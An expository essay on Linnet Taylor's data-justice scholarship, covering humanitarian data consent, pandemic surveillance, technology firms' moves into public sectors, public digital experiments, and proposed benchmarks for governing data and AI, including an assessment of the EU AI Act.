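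Some aid workers want to improve consent. Anna Kondakhchyan of the Cash Learning Partnership, a network concerned with cash aid, asked how consent could become more than a tick box. She also asked what an agency should do if a partner used people's data to sell them unwanted services or refuse them useful ones. Taylor thinks the second question answers the first, because nobody can give informed consent if the agency cannot guarantee how its partner will behave.

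Taylor prefers the approach of the Signal Code, a 2018 set of ethical obligations for humanitarian information work. She reads it as making an aid organisation fully responsible for what its commercial partners do. A company cannot gain legitimacy from the organisation, because the company's mission is profit. This settles who is responsible, but the refugee in Lebanon would still face a UN body with legal immunity. Taylor suggests that the host government and the aid organisation should each appoint monitors to check the other. That could work where the government wants to protect refugees, which is far from certain in many host countries.

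### The pandemic and sector transgressions

In 2020 the tracking methods that Taylor had studied in aid and development reached nearly everyone. With Gargi Sharma, Aaron Martin and Shazade Jameson, she edited *Data Justice and COVID-19*, a collection of 37 essays on the first wave of the pandemic. Sharma and Martin (2020), in *Global Data Justice and COVID-19*, summarise two trends from the collection. One was function creep, as governments used existing systems for public health surveillance. Uganda's tax authority, for example, used a cargo-tracking system to monitor truck drivers for COVID-19. The other was market-making, as technology companies used the emergency to enter public health.

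Some measures could easily outlast the emergency. Ghana passed an emergency law with no expiry date and no explicit definition of an emergency. Technology also left people out. Masiero (2020), in *Book review of Data Justice and COVID-19*, highlights the essay on Brazil, where emergency payments missed poorer communities that the crisis had already made more vulnerable. The book's contributors did not all oppose the technology, and their views depended partly on whether they trusted the government. Some Indigenous governments in North America used their own records of citizens to help health advocates.

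De Bengy Puyvallée (2020), in *Book review*, makes the fair criticism that the collection does not acknowledge that monitoring disease is a basic function of public health, or explain how digital contact tracing differs from the traditional kind. Health workers have long asked infected people whom they have met. To show that an app is worse, a critic must identify what it adds, such as a company's involvement or a record the police can use.

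Taylor's essay *The price of certainty* (2020) is about the people missing from pandemic data. She argues that governments should treat missing data as people they have overlooked, who are likely to be low-wage workers, the elderly, migrants or prisoners. She proposes an ethics of care, which starts from what people need and how they behave towards each other. She considers this more suitable than a utilitarian calculation of how many deaths each country should expect.

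Suppose a district reports few infections because its warehouse workers avoid tests. A model may classify the district as safe. An official who follows Taylor's approach would go there to ask why so few infections are reported, and might learn that workers lose their wages if they test positive. Sick pay would then improve both the workers' health and the data.

Officials who follow an ethics of care know whom to look for, but they still need statistics to decide how many nurses or vaccines to send. O'Donovan (2021), in *Making older people visible*, describes a "denominator problem" in data on care homes, where officials lacked a reliable count of residents. If 100 residents die and officials believe there are 1,000 when there are really 2,000, they calculate a death rate of 10 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

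The company involvement that worried Taylor most was the interface that Google and Apple built for contact-tracing apps. It let phones record that they had been near each other, so that an app could later warn someone who had been close to an infected person. Taylor says it also shared location data, but it used Bluetooth, and the companies barred apps that used it from collecting locations. Her argument about power does not depend on this detail. Almost all the world's smartphones ran on Google's or Apple's operating system, so health authorities that wanted an effective app had little choice but to accept the companies' design.

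Taylor draws on the philosopher Tamar Sharon, who applies Michael Walzer's idea that success in one sphere of life should not bring power in another. Google and Apple earned their advantage in digital goods, then gained influence over health, where expertise in epidemiology should count, and over politics, where democratic accountability should count. Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024), in *Sphere transgressions*, use this idea to examine the risks of big technology companies' expansion. Taylor and her colleagues call it "sector transgression" when a technology firm moves into a field whose expertise, norms and accountability it does not share.

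The interface also shows why privacy rules may not be enough. Its design protected users' privacy fairly well, but did not give the companies a mandate to shape health policy. *Why are sector transgressions so hard to govern?* (2023), a commentary on Europe's experience, argues that civil society finds companies' moves into new sectors hard to resist partly because privacy and data protection are used as instruments. Governments also loosened controls on private provision, which made the moves legal, and liked having cheap, efficient infrastructure.

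*Digital disruption or crisis capitalism?* (2022), a report for the European Artificial Intelligence Fund, documents similar moves into education, security, transport, payments and identity. It recommends "naming, blaming and claiming", in which campaigners identify a transgression, establish who was responsible, and seek accountability through lawsuits, documentation or public campaigns. In *Transgressive Tech* (2026), Taylor and five co-editors extend the argument to countries including Malaysia, Ethiopia, Colombia and India, and to border management in Greece, where the EU funds private vendors.

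In the same book, Vidushi Marda objects to focusing on moments of transgression. She argues that companies actively create public-sector demand by inventing needs within essential services that only new technology can meet. By the time a company enters a sector, officials may already believe they need it. The 2022 report identifies both government demand and company opportunism as causes, but its remedy starts with a transgression that campaigners can name. Marda's objection suggests that campaigners should start earlier, when a ministry first describes a shortage of teachers or nurses as a problem for software to solve.

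The concept also tends to take a sector's existing norms as the benchmark. Hospitals and border agencies have sometimes treated people badly when no technology company was involved, so a company's different norms are not always worse. The stronger complaint is about accountability, because patients and voters usually have some way to challenge a health ministry but not a phone manufacturer.

### Experiments on the public

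Some of these companies were also experimenting, since they did not know whether their products would work. Taylor discusses this problem in *Exploitation as innovation*, an article on research ethics in urban living labs, which are parts of a city where companies, researchers and local authorities test technology on people in everyday life. A city might, for example, change the street lighting outside its bars to see whether crowds become calmer. A university psychologist would normally need an ethics committee's approval for such a study. People walking home may not know they are taking part, and can avoid it only by taking another street.

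Taylor does not oppose all public experiments. In her 2021 article, she discusses how Japan's government marks out zones where scientists and the public can try out robots and see whether existing rules are adequate. If people dislike the results, the government can end the experiment. This gives the public a say that passers-by in a living lab may not have, although an app is harder to confine to a zone than a robot.

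PublicLab will study such experiments on a larger scale. Taylor won a €2 million grant from the European Research Council for the project, according to the International Institute of Social Studies. Its CORDIS entry gives as examples Facebook's emotional manipulation experiment on 600,000 people, the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and the testing of generative AI psychology chatbots on vulnerable users. The project aims to give people in mass digital experiments the same level of protection that researchers are supposed to give participants in traditional ones.

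This will be difficult with the chatbots, for example, because a company can change them every week and watch how users respond, whereas a clinical trial has a protocol, a list of participants and an end date. Ethics committees would have to review routine software updates if every change counted as an experiment, but if none did, a company could test a treatment on people in distress without telling them. PublicLab's first task is therefore to define when digital experimentation becomes problematic. It will also study experiments that companies or states run through intermediaries. For instance, if a clinic offers its patients a company's chatbot, they may never deal with the company that is learning from them.

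## How does Taylor think AI should be governed, and whom do current rules leave out?

Taylor argues that the rules for data and AI mostly serve the organisations they ought to restrain. In a study for the European Parliament, Lopez Solano, Taylor and colleagues write that data governance worldwide represents the interests of the largest technology firms and the states that host them, while everyone else mainly supplies data. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, because only wealthy companies and public bodies can develop and deploy it at scale, and even public bodies generally rely on commercial computing infrastructure.

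Trade policy shows the bias most clearly. According to the study, proposals discussed at the G20 and a 2020 draft text at the World Trade Organization both start from the principle that data should cross borders freely unless a state restricts them. The draft text allows restrictions for privacy and state security but mentions no other rights. Under this default, a health ministry that wants to keep hospital records in the country, for example, must justify doing so. Reversing the default would help a ministry with few lawyers, because a company would have to justify taking the records abroad.

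### Rules made elsewhere

Taylor was already worried about this imbalance when she studied phone data. In *The scramble for Africa's data* (2013), she asked how African countries could address privacy while companies were collecting data rather than afterwards, and how people with little access to technology could help shape the rules. She returned to the "global regulatory challenge of big data" in the chapter *Data subjects or data citizens* (2016). In European law a data subject is a person whom data describe, while a citizen also has a say in making the law.

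Lopez Solano and colleagues want the EU to consider how its laws affect people abroad, because other countries align their rules with the EU's to trade with it. They cite an argument that the EU's trade agreements let companies exploit data from the global South while the harm to privacy stays there.

AI also damages the environment. De Souza, Smith and Taylor (2024), in *Decolonial Data Law and Governance*, describe large data centres appearing in poorer countries, where big technology companies pay less for water and electricity and face weaker environmental rules. Stricter rules in Europe could reduce the damage there by moving it to these countries. The European Parliament study predicts that if governments limited data centres' energy use, the biggest platforms would probably look for more compliant authorities in lower-income countries.

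China, like Europe and the United States, sets terms for other countries. The study describes a "Beijing effect", in which China shapes their data governance by supplying their digital infrastructure. India has also pushed back against foreign companies. In 2021 a parliamentary committee recommended requiring foreign social media firms to open Indian offices in order to get full access to the market. Taylor's argument is therefore strongest for smaller countries, where companies have less to lose by leaving.

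### Responsibility and abnormal justice

Technology companies often say that they can govern themselves through ethics codes and "responsible AI". Lopez Solano, Taylor and their colleagues observe that self-regulation has become a focus of lobbying by firms that want to avoid binding law. They quote Luciano Floridi, Taylor's co-editor on *Group Privacy* and a leading proponent of data ethics, who concluded in 2021 that self-regulation had not worked. They also describe "regulatory entrepreneurship", in which a company launches a product without assessing its harms, waits for protests, and then asks for favourable rules because people are already using it. They do not measure how far lobbying changed any particular law.

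Taylor gives a political explanation for why voluntary codes fail. In *Can AI governance be progressive?*, Taylor (2023) distinguishes responsibility as an ideal from how the word is used in governance. For example, a company that publishes principles may persuade a ministry that it needs no further supervision. In the chapter's 2022 preprint, Taylor argues that such guidelines fail to deal adequately with who is included and with effects that appear later, such as environmental damage, and proposes Nancy Fraser's idea of abnormal justice as a better guide.

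In a normal dispute, the parties disagree only about the outcome. Two farmers arguing over a well agree that the dispute is about water, that it concerns the two of them, and that the local court will settle it. In an abnormal dispute, people disagree about all three, which Fraser calls the "what", the "who" and the "how" of justice. In a blog post, Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe apply these questions to data, asking whether data are a resource to share out or a means of sorting people, which people a system affects when its data cross borders, and whether to settle complaints through courts, governments or technical measures of fairness.

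A data centre in a poor country could raise all three questions. The company may treat it as a commercial matter, while local residents worry about their water supply. The government may consider only its own citizens, although the centre also processes data about people abroad. Residents could complain to a local planning office, a court in the company's home country or a regulator in Europe, but each might refer them elsewhere. A promise by the company to run the centre responsibly would not settle what the dispute is about, whose interests count or who should decide.

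Taylor wants AI governance to start from interests that the affected groups have defined themselves. She draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's agonistic pluralism, which holds that democracy should give lasting disagreements an outlet instead of expecting consensus. People living near a proposed data centre could therefore argue against building it at all, not just for reducing its water use.

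This is a good way to find out what residents want, but it works less well for groups that exist only in an analyst's program, because the members don't know they belong to one. A regulator also eventually has to decide whether the data centre may open. Mouffe's approach is a reason to let people reopen that decision later, but it doesn't settle what the regulator should decide.

Taylor had tried a different approach with the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova in *What is responsible and sustainable data science?* (2019). They point out that companies, academics and governments working on health data disagree about what "responsible" and "sustainable" mean. They suggest analysing data as a commons, a resource that a community shares under its own rules. This turns an argument about values into more practical questions, such as who may use the resource and who enforces the limits, though the community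 must still decide whom to admit.

### Four tests for governing data and AI

The European Parliament study turns these concerns into four benchmarks. Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*, present them as a reformulation of Taylor's three pillars for the age of AI:

- **Public infrastructure and public goods:** Do the benefits go mainly to the public, and does the arrangement protect services such as schools, hospitals and welfare?
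- **Inclusiveness:** Does it count everyone it affects, including migrants, people suspected of crimes and people in other countries?
- **Contestability and accountability:** Can people refuse, complain and obtain redress?
- **Global responsibility:** Does it take account of the effects that its rules and technology have elsewhere?

These benchmarks apply to institutions, so they are harder than the pillars to reduce to a privacy setting. They are less helpful when they conflict, for instance if a hospital system works better when nobody can opt out. The study does not fully rank them, but it says that a system people cannot contest needs more work, however pressing the public need.

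A Dutch scandal discussed in the 2022 study shows why the 2025 paper's main claim, stated in its title, is plausible. Officials looking for childcare benefit fraud flagged families because of attributes such as dual nationality. Lopez Solano and colleagues say that people designed and applied this method, and that automation was not the deciding factor. A law requiring human oversight of AI would therefore not have addressed the problem, but a rule against using nationality in this way could have.

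Regulating data about named individuals is also not enough. The study describes satellite images of settlements in South Sudan that showed no people. Such images would normally count as non-personal data. According to the study, militias hacked them and used them to find communities they had not yet attacked. This is a much more direct example of harm than the potential misuse of the Ivorian phone records.

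The authors consider six alternatives to the dominant models of data governance. One of them, personal data sovereignty, still treats data as a commodity but aims to give individuals more control over it. Most of the six were still pilots or proofs of concept in 2022.

| Model | Who controls the data | Example or use |
|---|---|---|
| Public data trust | A public institution, in consultation with residents | Barcelona's digital plan |
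| Data collaborative | An independent body acting for companies and public agencies | Health, transport and humanitarian projects |
| Data commons | A community or sector that shares the data | Scientific and health research |
| Data cooperative | Members who choose to contribute data | Platforms run by drivers or musicians |
| Indigenous data sovereignty | An Indigenous people, under its own laws and values | Māori data governance |
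| Personal data sovereignty | Individuals, usually through commercial intermediaries | Digital credentials that people hold themselves |

### Two models put to the test

Barcelona's plan, launched in 2018, treated data as public infrastructure, and the city put "data sovereignty" clauses in its service contracts to secure access to data. If such a clause gave the city a bus operator's travel records, it would help the city provide public goods, because the city could plan routes and change operators without losing the records. In South Africa, by contrast, the state could not easily replace the company that paid its welfare grants. But the city would have to pay for the infrastructure, and Lopez Solano and colleagues warn that public trusts may struggle to do so.

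Inclusiveness depends on whom the city consults, since an undocumented migrant may take the bus every day but stay away from a public meeting. Contestability is also uncertain, because residents can vote out the council, but a passenger would need a quicker way to object if the police asked for the travel records. The test of global responsibility is whether the model would still serve the public if other governments copied it. The study cites research on India by Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, who found that stewardship models favoured by industry tended to legitimise companies' claims to own data of public value.

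Māori data sovereignty starts from a people's authority over data about themselves, their land and their resources. Its principles also require collective benefit and a balance between individual and collective interests. The movement and New Zealand's statistics office agreed to design parts of the public data system together. Under the first benchmark, this could direct public data towards goods that Māori value. But according to the study, when a community's language technology becomes popular, it tends to end up on large companies' infrastructure, and the community loses control of it.

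The model is inclusive in that it recognises Māori, whom colonial governments counted without their consent. It still needs a way to decide who speaks for them, since power is unequal within communities too. The agreement gives Māori a way to contest official statistics, but progress in other areas of government has been difficult, and Māori who disagree with their representatives also need a way to object. The model does well on global responsibility because it draws on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, so other peoples can make similar claims without adopting Māori rules.

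Neither model would protect everyone. Warehouse workers grouped by an algorithm lack shared institutions like those of the Māori, and many live in cities without a data trust, so they depend on general law.

### The EU AI Act

In 2022, Lopez Solano and colleagues applied the benchmarks to the EU's draft AI Act. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, after changes that met some of their objections.

They objected that the draft treated AI as a product whose risks the developer could assess before selling it. The same facial recognition system might identify war victims, help police a city or monitor school exams, and the risk depends on how it is used. The adopted Act is still largely a product safety law. However, it requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use many high-risk systems, and it has separate rules for general-purpose AI models.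 Some of the scrutiny therefore now happens where a system is used, although the organisation that wants to use it does the assessment itself.

The draft also gave people harmed by AI no right to complain, either individually or through an interest group. Under the adopted Act, anyone who believes someone has broken its rules can complain to a market surveillance authority. People can also ask for an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, and consumer organisations can bring collective cases. That is a considerable improvement, but a complaint to the authority does not itself entitle anyone to compensation or a new decision. It may also come too late for an asylum seeker, who, according to the study, can be deported because of a faulty system and so lose the chance to make a claim. A lawyer may not know which system to challenge, because authorities register their high-risk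 migration systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public.

The strongest objection concerned software that claims to detect emotions from people's faces. The draft relied mainly on telling people about the software so that they could "step back from a given situation". A job applicant who steps back loses the job, a student may lose a qualification, and a refugee may be unable to reach safety. The study calls this forced consent. It also calls the technology pseudoscience and recommends banning it everywhere, because checking whether such a system is safe lends credibility to the claim that it works.

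Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidance extends the ban to recruitment. At borders, however, the Act classes emotion recognition and lie detectors as high-risk systems, which authorities may use if the systems meet certain requirements. Those requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The ban therefore does not protect refugees, who have the most to lose by refusing emotion recognition. It also does not stop European companies from selling systems abroad that employers in the EU may not use.

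Lopez Solano and colleagues would involve municipalities, unions and other interest groups in oversight to find harms that regulators miss. They think data protection authorities are too stretched to do this work alone. A tenant rejected by a landlord's software may assume it was bad luck, but a tenants' association that hears from 50 such tenants can see a pattern and take it to a regulator.

### Can governance change who has power?

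Hintz (2025), in *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance*, welcomes the benchmarks but says they need better ways for citizens to take part in decisions. He argues that governments choose what AI is for, and that they may use it to look for benefit fraud rather than tax evasion. A data trust could make that choice more visible without changing it.

Hintz looks to citizens' juries, community activism and civil society campaigns. His research with colleagues at the Data Justice Lab found that members of the public in the UK could discuss complex uses of data in depth, and that some of their recommendations influenced policy. But the juries usually gave participants no power to decide, and the organisers could steer discussion towards accepting a technology. Similarly, the tenants' association could bring a problem to the regulator but could not make the regulator act. Hintz identifies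 a real gap in the proposals, but his own evidence suggests that juries alone would not fill it.

Dencik (2025), in *What role can governance play in data justice?*, doubts that the politics of AI leave much room for governance. She calls the benchmarks ambitious and considered, but says that powerful interests are openly joining forces to develop AI without restraint and have pushed aside plans to govern it. She thinks the benchmarks will matter only if they take account of these politics and connect with political mobilisation. Hintz lends her argument some support by quoting a January 2025 announcement in which the British government promised to "turbocharge AI" and stop "blockers" from getting in the way of growth.

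Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) reply to the commentaries in *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*. They ask whether the "AI wars" have made data governance obsolete, and consider the arguments for contesting its capture and current limitations. In the new title, they accept that rules about data are only part of the task. Dencik is probably right that benchmarks will not persuade a government that has decided against regulation, but benchmarks could still help people who are already campaigning decide what to demand, such as a ban on emotion recognition at borders or a complaint procedure that remains open after deportation.
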